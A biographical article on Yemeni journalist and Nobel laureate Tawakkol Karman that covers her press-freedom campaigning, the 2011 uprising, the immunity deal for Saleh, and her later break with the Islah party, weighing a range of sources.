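# Tawakkol Karman: Her Career and Public Work

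## Journalism and the campaign for press freedom, 2005–2010

Tawakkol Karman (born 1979) is a Yemeni journalist and activist who became the best-known figure in her country's 2011 uprising and shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with the Liberians Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Leymah Gbowee. In 2005 she co-founded a press-freedom group, Women Journalists Without Chains (WJWC), which she still leads. From 2007 she also led weekly sit-ins outside the cabinet offices in Sana'a, the capital. The protests began over a newspaper licence and a text-message service, and grew to include almost any grievance people brought there.

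### Yemen under Saleh

Ali Abdullah Saleh had ruled North Yemen since 1978, and he ruled the united country after north and south merged in 1990. Yemen had a parliament, parties and elections, but according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Tawakkol Karman* (2026), an elite of tribal leaders, army officers and businessmen ruled in practice. The regime played rival groups off against each other and presented itself as the only stable choice. Jane Novak wrote in *Political Tribalism in al-Ja'ashen, Yemen* (2007) that after the 1994 civil war, a network of influential people came to hold power and operated largely above the law. Many tribal leaders also held government office.

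Karman belonged to Islah, the Yemeni Congregation for Reform, which was the main opposition party, and by 2010 she sat on its consultative council. Islah brought together Islamists linked to the Muslim Brotherhood and tribal and conservative figures, and it had governed alongside Saleh's party after the civil war. The Houthis, an armed movement from the north, fought the army in Saada province on and off from 2004. In the south, which had been a separate state until 1990, the Southern Movement protested against rule from Sana'a, and many of its supporters wanted to secede.

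The Press and Publications Law of 1990 gave some support to press freedom. One speaker at an open-air seminar, covered by the Yemen Times in *Journalists condemn Minister of Information* (2007), read its Article 33 as confirming the right of citizens, parties and organisations to issue publications. He said the problem was the officials who issued licences. The Ministry of Information treated registration as a favour it could refuse, and the state kept a monopoly on radio and television. Other articles of the law were restrictive. The Committee to Protect Journalists, or CPJ (2006), protested when prosecutors used Article 103, which bans anything that "prejudices the Islamic faith", against four journalists whose papers had reprinted the Danish cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad.

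CPJ's *Drawing Fire* pointed out that only a court could suspend a newspaper's licence, yet the ministry suspended three papers over the cartoons on its own authority. The bans lasted until May 2006. CPJ's *Yemen* (2006) reported that at least two dozen outspoken journalists had faced assault, prison or spurious lawsuits within two years. The government and the courts had shut at least seven newspapers in the previous year.

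### Women Journalists Without Chains

Karman founded Women Journalists Without Borders with seven other women journalists. She told the reporter Oliver Holmes, in CPJ's *Just off Freedom Square in Yemen*, that State Security then "created a twin company with the same name and the same logo" and gave the licence to that company. By her account, her group took a new name to get its own licence. She said State Security also routinely cloned newspapers, even hiring staff and printing the copies.

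WJWC applied for licences, campaigned for imprisoned journalists and kept count of abuses. Saddam Al-Ashmouri's *34 press freedom violations since January* (2007) reports that the group listed 34 violations in the first half of 2007, including threats, blocked websites and detention. That summer it published a blacklist of the worst offenders since 2005. According to BBC Monitoring's *Yemen journalists list press freedom violators*, WJWC attributed 96 violations to National Security (an intelligence agency), 95 to the Ministry of Information, 54 to the Interior Ministry, 45 to the Political Security Office and 11 to a military unit.

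The percentages beside those numbers imply a total of about 345, which is hard to reconcile with 34 in half a year. The gap is probably due in part to the half-year report leaving out refused licences and telephone threats. Double counting may explain some more of it, because WJWC had also drawn on statistics from Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders and the US State Department. Aidroos al-Naqib, an MP on parliament's media committee, said he did not know the criteria but found the list "a bit close to reality". The list is more reliable for identifying who was responsible for the harm than for measuring its extent.

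Women Journalists Without Chains (WJWC) still documents abuses, but its work now extends far beyond Yemeni newspapers. The Tawakkol Karman Office published *Iran's Brutal Suppression of Popular Protests Condemned by Women Journalists Without Chains* alongside other statements, including one about the road from Taiz to Lahj. According to WJWC, checkpoints of the separatist Southern Transitional Council closed that road on 27 December 2025 and kept hundreds of civilians out of Aden. In early 2026, WJWC accused the Houthis of abducting and torturing women, and reported attacks on aid convoys and medical facilities in Sudan.

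### What she argued

Karman was a public speaker before WJWC existed. In 2004, before going up to the podium to give a paper on human rights at a conference, she took off her niqab, or face veil, showing her face in public for the first time as an adult. She gave partly practical reasons in Nadia Al-Sakkaf's *Renowned activist and press freedom advocate Tawakul Karman to the Yemen Times* (2010). "People need to see you, to associate and relate to you," she said of women in activism. She added that the face veil is a custom and that Islam does not require it. She urged other women activists to do the same, but the women Holmes saw her lead in 2009 still wore black face veils.

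Her best-known article of these years is "Burning embassies is not the way" (Yemen Times, 2006), published after crowds had burned Danish and Swedish embassies in Damascus and Beirut. She condemned the Danish cartoons of the Prophet and wrote that her heart was filled with love for him. But she argued that modern communications made it impossible for anyone to stop such drawings from appearing, and that demanding the closure of the Danish paper showed "a lack of common sense". She thought it more sensible for Muslims to use the West's free press to explain Islam. Rage, she argued, made obscure cartoonists famous, and burning embassies confirmed the picture of Muslims that the cartoonists had wanted to draw.

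She also accused Arab governments of stirring up the anger for their own ends. She based this more on suspicion than evidence, pointing mainly to the burning of two embassies at about the same time. CPJ reported a milder claim, that the affair drew attention away from the Syrian government's troubles. She did not mention the Yemeni editors then in trouble for reprinting the cartoons, although her argument plainly applied to them.

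Karman applied the same reasoning to people on her own side of politics. When a Committee for Vice and Virtue issued a fatwa on women in politics, women's organisations loudly denounced it. In an interview excerpted in The Immanent Frame's *Vice, virtue, and Yemeni women part III*, Karman said the loud response was a mistake. She argued that the cleric Abdul-Majid al-Zindani had a right to his opinion, that many other scholars accepted that a woman could be president, and that the outcry had only made the committee bigger. Her position was consistent, but it was also convenient for a member of Islah, where al-Zindani was a leading figure.

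### Bilakoyood and the first sit-ins

On 2 May 2007 the Ministry of Information refused to let WJWC publish a newspaper. According to the Yemen Times article *Journalists without Chains demand a newspaper license* (2007), Karman argued that under the law an organisation needed no licence and had only to notify the ministry, which then had ten days to reply. Officials told her she could apply as a private person instead, but when she did, they refused that application too. By her count, the ministry had turned down more than 60 other requests since 2006.

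WJWC had another outlet, Bilakoyood ("without chains"), which sent human-rights news from around the country to people's mobile phones. It ran for about a year with official permission, and the 1990 law did not cover text messages. After the service became popular, the Ministry of Information ordered the Telecommunications Ministry to cancel the permission. The trade-press article *Yemen SMS news ban attacked by journalists* dates the ban on Bilakoyood and a rival service, Nass, to June 2007, soon after critics of the president had been exchanging remarks by text. Prime Minister Ali Mujawar agreed to unblock political websites but wanted text news suspended until the ministry had drafted a law governing it.

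The sit-ins probably began before this ban made news, although accounts of Karman's career tend to trace them to it. Protesters held their ninth weekly sit-in on 10 July, which would put the first in mid-May, after the newspaper refusal. The text ban then gave the new protest its most concrete demand.

The protesters met on Tuesdays in front of the cabinet building and named the spot Freedom Square. Holmes described the form the sit-ins had settled into by 2009, with a small ring of men around Karman, a larger ring of women around the men, and soldiers who forgot their role and listened. In June 2007 the lawyer Khalid al-Anisi, head of the rights group HOOD, suggested adding Friday prayers, and Karman asked preachers across the country to devote that day's sermon to constitutional freedoms. An Islah MP led the prayer in the square and asked the prime minister to resign. The Yemen Times, in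 *Government* (2007), noted that Karman and al-Anisi were both affiliated with Islah. People from the party clearly helped sustain the protest, but it was never Islah's alone. The leader of the Nasserite party pressed the information minister over the blocked services, and Socialists later spoke in the square.

On 16 July parliament passed a resolution to unblock WJWC's text news service, Bilakoyood, but the government ignored it, as Al-Ashmouri (2007) reported in *Women journalists stage sit-in protesting discrimination*. All the other text services resumed. Karman said the government was singling out Bilakoyood because women ran it. Sakhr al-Wajeeh, an MP who led a parliamentary group against corruption, said the government seemed to be targeting whoever protested. His explanation fits the timing better, because WJWC was by then organising weekly sit-ins, though the government could easily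 have had both motives. He also argued that the services should have stayed open because no law covered text news, and that a ministry with a complaint should have gone to court.

### The villagers of al-Ja'ashin

By July 2007 the protesters were demanding the release of the imprisoned journalist Abdulkarim al-Khaiwani as well as licences, and some wanted the Ministry of Information abolished. A case unrelated to the press changed the sit-ins the most.

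Al-Ja'ashin is a rural area in Ibb governorate, south of Sana'a, where Sheikh Mohammed Ahmed Mansour ran what Novak called a state within a state. He had a private prison and charged villagers a tenth of their harvest on top of state taxes. In January 2007 he expelled about 400 people who could not pay. The sheikh said the opposition had made the story up. A parliamentary inquiry found that the complaints were genuine, but parliament's leadership refused to discuss the inquiry's report, and most MPs walked out. After nearly three months in tents and fields, the villagers went home, where they faced cut water pipes and gunfire over their heads.

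A year later, displaced villagers were in Sana'a, and in March 2008 WJWC lent them its office for a news conference. The Yemen Times recorded their testimony in *Ja'ashin victims tell their story* (2008). One man said he had spent three months chained in the sheikh's prison, where guards threw cold water on the inmates at night. Another said soldiers had pulled out his fingernails. According to al-Anisi, the Interior Ministry had offered to settle the matter if the organisers cancelled the event. Karman said the sheikh, who sat in the state's Shura Council, treated citizens "as if he owns them".

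The villagers staged 12 sit-ins and went home in April. Al-Ashmori (2008), in *Al-Jaashin go home at last*, reported that 25 of them shared about $23,000 from an unknown source, a small part of what they said Mansour had taken. An MP promised that it would not happen again, but it did, and Women Journalists Without Chains (WJWC) later opened a camp for displaced women and children from the area. In *WJWC establish camp for al-Ja'ashin displaced women, calls for provide them redress*, the group blamed the government's inaction on the sheikh's closeness to Saleh. The land case strengthened Karman's view that Saleh had to go.

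By about 2010 the sit-ins in the square had taken up a wider range of causes. Women Journalists Without Chains' *In 32nd sit-in of WJWC, photography banned, protesters detained* lists among them jailed journalists, the closed southern newspaper Al-Ayyam, people detained over the Saada war and the families from al-Ja'ashin. Karman explained the change to Al-Sakkaf in June 2010: "you cannot separate one right from another."

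Karman still followed media law closely. She had gone through a draft bill on broadcasting and websites, and in the same interview she objected that a new site would have to pay more than $100,000 for a licence. The bill would also have let the minister punish media companies without a court ruling, and sent a tenth of the licence fees to a fund he controlled.

### Threats and results

Callers threatened to throw Karman off the mountains around Sana'a, and others threatened prison or death. She told Al-Sakkaf that officials also offered her a government post and money. She refused both. In 2009 soldiers forced the women out of the square and broke their cameras, so the women protested a few hundred yards away. At a protest in 2010 a woman tried to stab Karman with a jambiya, a curved dagger, but Karman's supporters stopped the attack. On 12 October that year security forces broke up a demonstration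 for the al-Ja'ashin villagers and arrested about 40 people. They held Karman for three hours and reportedly mistreated her, according to FIDH's *Arrest of Ms. Karman Tawakkol* (2010). WJWC's executive director, Bushra al-Surabi, went to hospital after officers sprayed her with an incendiary substance.

Despite this, the protesters made some specific gains. Two opposition websites came back in June 2007, and by the end of July so had every text service except WJWC's own. Karman also said that her group had helped newspapers recover their permits. The editor Muhammad al-Maqaleh, whom unknown men had held for four months, came to the square after his release and told the crowd, "My release came as a result of your struggle," according to Women Journalists Without Chains' *WJWC decries violations made against rights freedoms*. He had some basis for this view, but his statement does not prove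 that the protests led to his release.

The protesters did not win their larger demands. Bilakoyood stayed shut. WJWC got neither its newspaper nor the radio station it had added to its demands, and Karman had no broadcaster of her own until she set up Belqees TV after the uprising. In 2009, the government created a special court for press cases, and by Karman's count, State Security barred the sale of eight newspapers.

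The sit-ins built up a crowd of practiced protesters. Al-Anisi recalled that only a few activists and journalists had stood before the cabinet three years earlier. Now students from the universities of Sana'a and Amran were joining farmers and opposition politicians, and he told them that the protesters were asking the regime to leave. Karman told the students to keep going, saying that young people started revolutions. In January 2011, while she was leading student protests against Saleh, security forces arrested her again.

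## The 2011 uprising and the Nobel Peace Prize

### From ten people to a camp

On 14 January 2011 protesters in Tunisia drove President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali from power. For more than three years before that, Karman had mostly asked Saleh's government for specific concessions, such as a licence or a prisoner's release. She told the New Yorker reporter Dexter Filkins that Ben Ali's fall struck her "like a lightning bolt" and convinced her that the whole regime had to go. Speakers at her sit-ins had already been asking the regime to leave, but Ben Ali's fall made that demand look achievable.

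Filkins described the first nights of the protests in *Why The Future Of Yemen Is So Important* (2011), a Fresh Air radio interview about his New Yorker report. Karman and about ten others gathered outside Sana'a University to praise the Tunisians. The next night 50 people came, then 300, and within a week about 1,000.

On 22 January three men in plain clothes stopped the car carrying Karman and her husband and took her to prison. She wrote in the Guardian that April that she had spent 36 hours in a women's prison, in chains. Students, activists and politicians demonstrated for her in most of Yemen's provinces, and she called the arrest "a defining moment in the Yemeni revolution". Accounts of her detention range from a few hours to Filkins's three days. Her own figure fits best with Iona Craig's report for Index on Censorship, written on 24 January, the morning of Karman's release. Craig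 added that Karman was reportedly continuing a hunger strike until the authorities freed 18 of her supporters.

Like Karman, Mohammed Allow, president of the rights group HOOD, saw her arrest as decisive. He called it "the changing point of the Yemeni revolution" in The National's *Yemen's mother of the revolution is Nobel Peace Prize winner*.

Saleh then sent her a warning through her brother Tariq, a poet who had supported the president. By Filkins's account, Saleh said that nobody disobeyed him and that he would kill Karman if Tariq did not control her. Rosen (2011), in *Yemen’s state-funded thugs*, gave a slightly different version, in which Saleh told Tariq to put her under house arrest and quoted the saying "Whoever splits the stick of obedience, kill him." Karman took this as a threat but carried on, and Tariq was soon reading anti-government poems at the demonstrations.

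At a protest on 29 January, Karman called for a "Day of Rage" on 3 February. On 2 February, Saleh promised not to run for president again in 2013 and said his son would not succeed him. He had broken a similar promise before the 2006 election. About 20,000 people demonstrated in Sana'a on 3 February, but they had to gather elsewhere because armed members of the ruling party had occupied Tahrir ("liberation") Square. The newspaper editor Nadia al-Sakkaf said the movement's real momentum began that day, and in *The Politicization of Yemen's Youth Revolution* (2011) she treated the earlier Tuesday sit-ins as its forerunner.

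The protests grew unevenly. One Friday in February, while Hosni Mubarak was still president of Egypt, Rosen watched a march of fewer than 20 people, two of them women. As security men closed in and the marchers scattered, Karman smiled and shouted for Saleh's downfall. On 11 February, the night Mubarak resigned, thousands came to the roundabout by the university. Men paid by the state attacked them with clubs and knives and kept them out of Sanaa's Tahrir Square. Two days later the protesters named the space outside the university Taghyeer ("Change") Square, a name that differs from Tahrir by little more than a letter. Protesters camped there from 17 February, and Karman lived in a tent in the camp for much of the year.

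### What held the camp together

The protesters in Change Square agreed on very little beyond Saleh's removal. Students and independent activists had started the protests. Islah and its partners in the Joint Meeting Parties, an opposition alliance that included the Socialists, brought numbers and organisation. Sadiq al-Ahmar, head of the powerful Hashid tribal federation, declared his support. Houthis and southerners who wanted to secede also joined. In the headline of her Guardian article, Karman claimed that the revolution was uniting the country, which Saleh could not do.

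They managed this mainly by putting off their disagreements. The political scientist Stacey Philbrick Yadav argued in MERIP's *Tawakkul Karman as Cause and Effect* (2011) that the opposition parties were already practiced at doing so. For years they had kept quiet about women's rights because the issue could have split their alliance, and had campaigned on the rights of citizens instead. Karman took a similar approach in the square, stressing unity and the points of procedure on which everyone agreed. The protesters also made practical arrangements. Karman sat on a council of protest groups, according to Gulf News' *Tawakul, mother of revolution* (2011), and the Global Nonviolent Action Database records that activists cleared the camp of weapons.

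State violence also united people. Human Rights Watch's *Unpunished Massacre* (2013) reports that on 18 March, dozens of men in civilian clothes opened fire with military assault rifles as tens of thousands finished their midday prayers. More than 50 protesters died. By May, soldiers who had defected were guarding the camp.

Karman's position became more difficult as the movement grew. One day the Islah cleric Abdul-Majid al-Zindani told a crowd of perhaps 10,000 that the caliphate was coming. Filkins found her furious in a tent beside the stage. "This is a youth movement, not a religious one," she told him, in a passage quoted by the blog Progress Pond. She had argued against letting al-Zindani speak and lost, though a few years earlier she had defended his right to his opinion about women in politics.

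Yadav placed Karman with a centrist group of Muslim Brothers who, partly through the work of the party's women, were gaining influence in Islah as its hardliners lost it. That description is better than Filkins's "not Islamist at all", which is hard to reconcile with Karman's seat on Islah's consultative council. Karman herself held that the young protesters and the parties needed each other to bring down the regime.

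Saleh tried to use the same divide. In a speech in mid-April, he accused the women in the square of mixing with men in ways Islam forbids. The Yemen Times (2011) reported that thousands of women marched against him in Sana'a over the next two days, in one of the largest protests since February. One marcher responded that the constitution guaranteed her right to demonstrate.

### The march of 11 May

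Saleh had given his word that he would step down, but in late April he avoided signing the Gulf initiative, a plan for him to resign in return for immunity. The protesters now argued about how to force him out. Al-Harazi (2011) reported that one Facebook group wanted to march on the presidential palace whatever the losses. Protest leaders announced ten days of strikes and marches that would end at the palace on 20 May, according to The World (2011). Many activists regretted an earlier march on the state television station, which had ended in violence.

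On 11 May, security forces fired on thousands of people who had marched out of Change Square. Other organisers held this against Karman for months. Solomon and Ghobari (2011), in *Yemen Nobel laureate a figure of hope, controversy*, wrote that she had defied an agreement among organisers by standing on a platform and urging people to march to the presidential palace. One organiser told them that 13 people had died and that Karman "didn't apologize for it."

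Reports from the day give a different destination. The Associated Press (2011) and VOA News, in *At Least 9 Dead, Dozens Wounded in Violence Against Yemen Protesters* (2011), said the marchers were heading for the Cabinet building. Kasinof (2011), in *Forces Fire on Protesters in 3 Cities Across Yemen*, and Arab News named the prime minister's office. Even the state news agency, Saba, which accused the marchers of planning to storm public buildings, named the cabinet and Sana'a Radio in *One Yemeni killed in illegal march in Sana’a* (2011).

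Independent protesters had planned to march to the palace that morning but dropped the idea because they expected heavy gunfire. Karman told the Associated Press that plans for palace marches were developing. She may have named the palace from the platform, or the later account may have merged those plans with the march that took place.

The 13 protesters were killed during the march, though some later accounts say Karman called for it in response to their deaths. According to the Yemen Times' *At least 13 protesters killed in Sana'a*, soldiers and snipers fired just after the marchers had put up tents in front of the troops' lines. The shooting lasted for hours, and rebel soldiers near the camp fought government troops. The reported death toll in Sana'a rose through the day from one to six to at least ten, which is consistent with the critics' figure of 13.

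Karman very probably did call for the march. Saba named her as an instigator, together with the opposition politician Hamid al-Ahmar. That is weak evidence on its own, since Saba also claimed that al-Ahmar's men had shot the protesters, while witnesses blamed government snipers and soldiers. But Basindwa, one of her defenders, gave a compatible account in the undated article *In loyalty to Tawakkol Karman*. The article, which seems to concern this march, praised her for leading the young people "shoulder to shoulder" when some of them were killed.

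Whether she broke an agreement is less certain. VOA News described the march as part of the protesters' escalation plan. A protest leader told Arab News that two leading activists, whom he did not name, had decided on the march that day, and that many people stayed behind because they disagreed. An independent youth committee said it had neither called nor planned any march. Kasinof also reported that Islah's leaders had been pressing for marches on government buildings, so the anger at Karman was partly anger at her party.

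The soldiers and snipers were responsible for the deaths. Basindwa also argued that the regime wanted the revolution to stay in its square, since officials had said nobody would attack protesters who remained there. That is a serious argument for leaving the camp at some point, but it does not answer the critics' strongest objection, which is that earlier that same morning other protesters had foreseen the shooting and cancelled their own march. In September, after troops killed at least 26 people on another march, the opposition leader Mohammed Abdel-Malik Mutawakel said in the Los Angeles Times' *Yemen troops fire on protesters, killing at least 26* (2011) that protesters should not have gone to guarded places, but he blamed Saleh's soldiers for the bloodshed.

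### Was she the leader?

Supporters called Karman the "Mother of the Revolution", and her actions in January and early February do much to justify the title. She was among the first to call for Saleh's fall in the street, and her arrest drew larger crowds than her rallies had. One night in February, Filkins saw her climb onto a stage in front of about a thousand people, nearly all men, and take the microphone. The men looked at one another as if to ask who she was, then followed her chants.

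Karman never commanded the movement, however, and others were involved from the start. Mizar Ghanem, a student leader, described it to Rosen as a "youth and student revolution" whose supporters first came out on 16 January. Al-Sakkaf argued that the young people, lacking unity and organisation, then lost control to experienced politicians. Karman belonged to both groups, as an early street organiser and a senior member of the largest opposition party, which helps explain why independents distrusted her.

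By October her influence in the square had declined. Solomon and Ghobari reported that many organisers had stopped working with her because of her individualistic style. A protester told the BBC's Lina Sinjab that Karman did not listen to people and was "a dictator calling for freedom". Sinjab's *Tawakul Karman* reports similar criticism from a women's rights activist, who hoped the Nobel Prize would change how Karman worked. Karman was one of several leaders and the best known abroad, but she was more important at the beginning than later.

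### The Nobel Peace Prize

On 7 October 2011 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Karman, President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and the Liberian peace activist Leymah Gbowee. It honoured them "for their non-violent struggle for the safety of women" and for women's right to take full part in peace-building. They shared 10 million Swedish kronor (about $1.5 million) equally. At 32, Karman was the youngest Peace Prize winner up to that time and the first Arab woman to win any Nobel Prize. She heard the news in her tent and said she had not known anyone had nominated her.

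The committee based its reasoning on Resolution 1325, which the UN Security Council adopted in October 2000. In *Award ceremony speech*, the committee's chairman, Jagland (2011), said it was the first resolution to treat violence against women in wartime as a matter of international security. It also called for women to join peace processes on an equal footing with men. He said the world was far from that goal, citing a survey of recent peace talks in which women made up fewer than 8% of negotiators and fewer than 3% of signatories.

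The resolution fits the two Liberians better than Karman. Gbowee had organised women against a civil war and pressured the men negotiating its end. Jagland said Johnson Sirleaf's whole life had realised the resolution's aims, but he did not link Karman to it so directly. He praised her sit-ins, her training of other women and her campaign for democracy and tolerance, and accurately called her "one of the leaders" of the demonstrations in Change Square. He also argued that her life showed that Islam was no obstacle to women's rights, and that Islam had to be "part of the solution".

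Several critics thought the award came too early. The journalist Nesrine Malik told Kasinof and Worth (2011) that Karman was young and had been active for only a few years, and that the committee was rewarding hope. Many had expected the prize to go to someone from Egypt or Tunisia, where protesters had removed their rulers. Malik's objection is fair about results, but it leaves out more than three years of weekly protests before 2011.

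Yadav thought Karman deserved the prize but that the committee had given the wrong reason. Karman wanted political freedom for all Yemenis and, Yadav wrote, was "decidedly not" calling for women's rights. Other Yemeni women had worked for women's rights for decades, including Fawziyya Nu'man, who promoted girls' education from inside the system, and the independent activist Ra'ufa Hasan, both of whom had died in 2011. Yadav overstated this a little, since by her own account Karman had fought for women's leadership inside Islah. But Karman's Nobel lecture largely supports Yadav's view, because Karman said in it that women's problems could be solved only in a free and democratic society.

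Others worried about her party. Letta Tayler reported in Human Rights Watch's *Nobel Laureate Tawakkol Karman Demands Security Council Take Action on Yemen* (2011) that some feared the prize would strengthen conservative Islamists. But Nadia Mostafa, a professor at Cairo University, told Kasinof and Worth that the choice showed Islamists could be women activists and fight for human rights. Tayler also reported complaints of self-promotion. Within hours of the announcement, WJWC was asking people to vote for Karman in a Time magazine list of influential people.

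In Sana'a the criticism mostly gave way to celebration, and a ruling-party website congratulated Karman. The youth activist Atiaf al-Wazir called her controversial but said everyone was happy, because the prize showed that the world supported peaceful protest. A taxi driver told Sinjab that he was proud too, but that business was dead and the prize would not change that.

### The Nobel lecture

Karman (2011) began her *Nobel Lecture*, given in Oslo on 10 December, by discussing what counts as peace. She argued that rulers who turn their weapons on their own people are waging a war "far more bitter" than war between states, and that people who live quietly under such rulers have only a "peace of graves". On this view, ending oppression is part of making peace, and a dictator's killings concern other countries too. She called such a ruler "a real threat to world peace" and asked other countries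 to support the protesters as they would any people under attack.

This definition is also the best answer to those who thought a protest leader an odd choice for a peace prize. If oppression is a kind of war, then resisting it without weapons is peace work. However, the definition also makes it harder to call a settlement peace when it stops the shooting but leaves the oppressors unpunished. Yemen's politicians had just signed such a settlement.

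Her second theme was non-violence. She said that Yemenis owned more than 70 million firearms, yet millions had left their weapons at home and marched with flowers. The figure is probably too high, since it would mean about three guns for every Yemeni, but few people doubted that the country was heavily armed. On behalf of the revolution's youth, she pledged to keep the struggle peaceful however many people the state killed. Her models were Gandhi, Nelson Mandela and, above all, Martin Luther King.

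Most of the marchers were peaceful, but some protesters threw rocks and petrol bombs. Defected troops protected the camp, and in late May al-Ahmar's tribal supporters fought Saleh's forces around al-Ahmar's house in Sana'a, as the Yemen Times (2011) reported. The peaceful protest depended in part on armed men who had their own reasons for wanting Saleh out.

Karman then set out four stages through which she said every Arab revolution must pass:

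1. Topple the dictator and his family.
2. Topple his security and military services and his networks of patronage.
3. Set up the institutions of a transitional state.
4. Move to constitutional rule and a modern, civil and democratic state.

She said revolutions could not skip any of these. She also wanted foreign governments to freeze the assets of a regime's leading figures as soon as an uprising began, and to send those figures to the International Criminal Court, because "there should be no immunity for killers".

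### Resolution 2014 and the Gulf initiative

She had been making that case for months. In September, while troops were killing protesters, the UN envoy Jamal Benomar and the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council came to Sana'a to negotiate. Karman told Al Jazeera that they should pack their bags, because they had come "to legalize all these killings". Human Rights Watch also opposed immunity, though Tayler thought the remark less than constructive.

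The Nobel Prize gave her a way to take the argument abroad. In October she went to New York, where she met the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and led rallies outside the UN headquarters. She wanted the Security Council to freeze Saleh's assets, ban him from travelling and refer him to the International Criminal Court. According to Yadav, she feared that the Council would simply repeat the Gulf initiative.

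On 21 October the council passed Resolution 2014 by 15 votes to none. The resolution strongly condemned the government's violence against protesters but, much as Karman had feared, it also backed the Gulf initiative, including immunity for Saleh. Karman attended the vote and criticised it. A week later she met Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, whose photograph she kept at home beside those of Gandhi, King and Mandela. WJWC had received American government money, according to Filkins, but Karman still criticised the Obama administration, saying that it was giving Saleh guarantees while Yemenis had been camping in the squares for nine months.

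Resolution 2014 added to the pressure on Saleh. It gave Benomar 30 days to report back, and the Yemen Peace Project reported at the time that he stayed in Sana'a as the deadline approached and pressed both sides to finish the deal. Saleh signed it in Riyadh on 23 November, agreeing to transfer his powers to his vice-president, Abd Rabbuh Mansur Hadi. Parliament later granted Saleh and his associates full immunity, and in February 2012 Hadi won an election as the only candidate. Karman did not mention the agreement in her Nobel lecture, 17 days after the signing, but her line about immunity was plainly aimed at it.

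Defenders of immunity said Saleh would not have signed without it. They had a strong case, because ten months of protest, a split in the army and international condemnation had not removed him. Karman offered no quick alternative. Yemen had not joined the International Criminal Court, so a case against Saleh would have needed a referral from the Security Council, which had just backed the deal. Her second stage was also risky. Filkins counted 27 or 28 of Saleh's relatives in official posts, including a son who commanded the Republican Guard, and warned that the state might fall apart if they all left at once.

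Critics opposed immunity because of what Saleh might do next. Shortly before Hadi's election, the Yemen Peace Project argued in *The Life March* that the provision had driven several revolutionary factions away from the political process and that nothing in the deal would stop Saleh from meddling. In Karman's terms, Yemen had finished only half of the first stage, since the dictator had gone but his family had not, and was skipping to the third. Saleh called the agreement a "coup", according to vom Bruck, Alwazir and Wiacek. By March 2012 he was again mocking the new government, saying it could not "put one brick on top of another".

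## Islah, exile and her positions on Yemen's war

Immunity allowed Saleh to stay in Yemen and remain active in politics. By early 2015 his party had allied with the Houthis, who had driven out the government that replaced him. Islah sided with the government. Karman also opposed the Houthis, but within a few years she had fallen out with Islah over the foreign armies fighting on the government's side.

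### Inside Islah

Islah dates from 1990. Outsiders often call it the Yemeni branch of the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement that began in Egypt, although its membership is broader. Karman's seat on its consultative council gave her a voice in the party, but she did not control it.

Karman defended her membership in Islah on practical grounds. Islah needed young people, she said, but "the youth also need the parties to help them organise", and neither could overthrow Saleh alone. She also did not want other countries to label the revolution an Islamic one. These aims were hard to combine, because the more people and organisers Islah supplied, the easier it became to call the revolution Islah's.

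Her clearest break with the party's conservatives was over child marriage. She wanted a law to stop girls from marrying before 17, and most of the party disagreed. She told Human Rights Watch that the revolution "didn't happen just to solve political problems" and that child marriage was the most important of the social problems it had to address. Her position counts against Yadav's view that she was not campaigning for women's rights. Karman still maintained that no other Yemeni party was as open to women as Islah. Both could be true, since the party's women were gaining influence but had not won this argument. In the statement she prepared for the UN Security Council in August 2026, Karman wrote that over 30% of Yemeni girls marry before 18.

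### Egypt in 2013

Mohamed Morsi, a Brotherhood politician, won Egypt's presidency in 2012. When huge crowds demanded his resignation on 30 June 2013, Karman supported them. After the army removed him and suspended the constitution on 3 July, she turned against the generals.

Karman argued that Morsi was Egypt's first democratically elected leader and that 60% of voters in a referendum had approved the constitution. She warned that a coup could make people lose faith in democracy and so help extremists. She tried to enter Egypt to join the protests against the coup, but the authorities turned her away for "security reasons" and deported her to Sana'a. Later she condemned the arrests of Brotherhood leaders and the violence against Morsi's supporters at their protest camps.

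Her position was consistent. She thought protesters could press a president to resign, as she had pressed Saleh, but that an army had no right to remove an elected one. She seems to have given little weight to the risk that the army would use the protests she was supporting.

### How the transition failed

Yemen's own transition still looked hopeful at that point. The National Dialogue Conference, UN-supported talks on the country's future political system, ran from March 2013 to January 2014, and the Houthis took part. Among many other things, delegates agreed that women should make up at least 30% of decision-making bodies. Karman has since called the result "a historic national consensus", but the delegates left the map of a new federal state to a committee under President Hadi, and the Houthis rejected the six regions it drew.

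In September 2014 Houthi fighters took Sana'a. According to the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 2018*, they forced the government to sign a UN-brokered deal for a unity government. In January 2015 they seized the presidential palace, and the government resigned. In February they dissolved parliament and replaced it with a committee allied with Saleh's party. Hadi escaped house arrest and went to Aden, then fled to Saudi Arabia in March, when the Houthis attacked the south. The Saudi-led coalition entered the war that month.

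Karman said in January 2015 that Saleh and the Houthis were working together to undo the 2011 revolution, and their alliance soon became open. She also objected to bringing Houthi fighters into the army, as one plan proposed, unless they surrendered their weapons. She complained that some foreign governments wanted to leave the Houthis alone because the group was also fighting al-Qaeda.

Karman left Yemen for Istanbul after the Houthi takeover. She already had Turkish citizenship, which Turkey's foreign minister had presented to her in October 2012. In December 2020 she reported that the Houthis had looted and taken over her home and office in Yemen.

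### The coalition and the break with Islah

Karman lost her home to the Houthis, but she did not support the coalition fighting them. She complained that it treated the war "just as a battle to fire bombs and throw missiles" and ignored the consequences, and she called for an immediate end to the air strikes.

By February 2018 she was also attacking the coalition's aims. At the Warwick Economics Summit she said "reckless adventurism" had driven Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to intervene, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yemen Islamist party suspends membership of Nobel laureate Karman*. She accused both countries of trying to divide Yemen by backing southern separatists against the government they had intervened to restore, according to Middle East Eye's *Yemen Islamist party suspends membership of Nobel laureate Karman*. In a Reuters interview covered in Informed Comment's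 *Yemeni Peace Nobelist Karman* (2018), she called for an end to the "Saudi-Emirati occupation".

"Occupation" is a contentious word for armies fighting on behalf of a country's recognised government. Karman's best argument for it was the support for separatists, because arming the government's rivals was not simply helping the government.

Islah suspended her that month, saying in a statement carried by Times of Oman that her remarks "do not represent the Islah party and its policies". She had ignored the party's earlier appeals to stop, according to Gulf News' *Yemen’s Islah suspends Karman’s membership*. Islah had good reason to be nervous, because it was allied with Hadi, who depended on the coalition, yet Saudi Arabia and the UAE both regarded the Muslim Brotherhood as a terrorist organisation.

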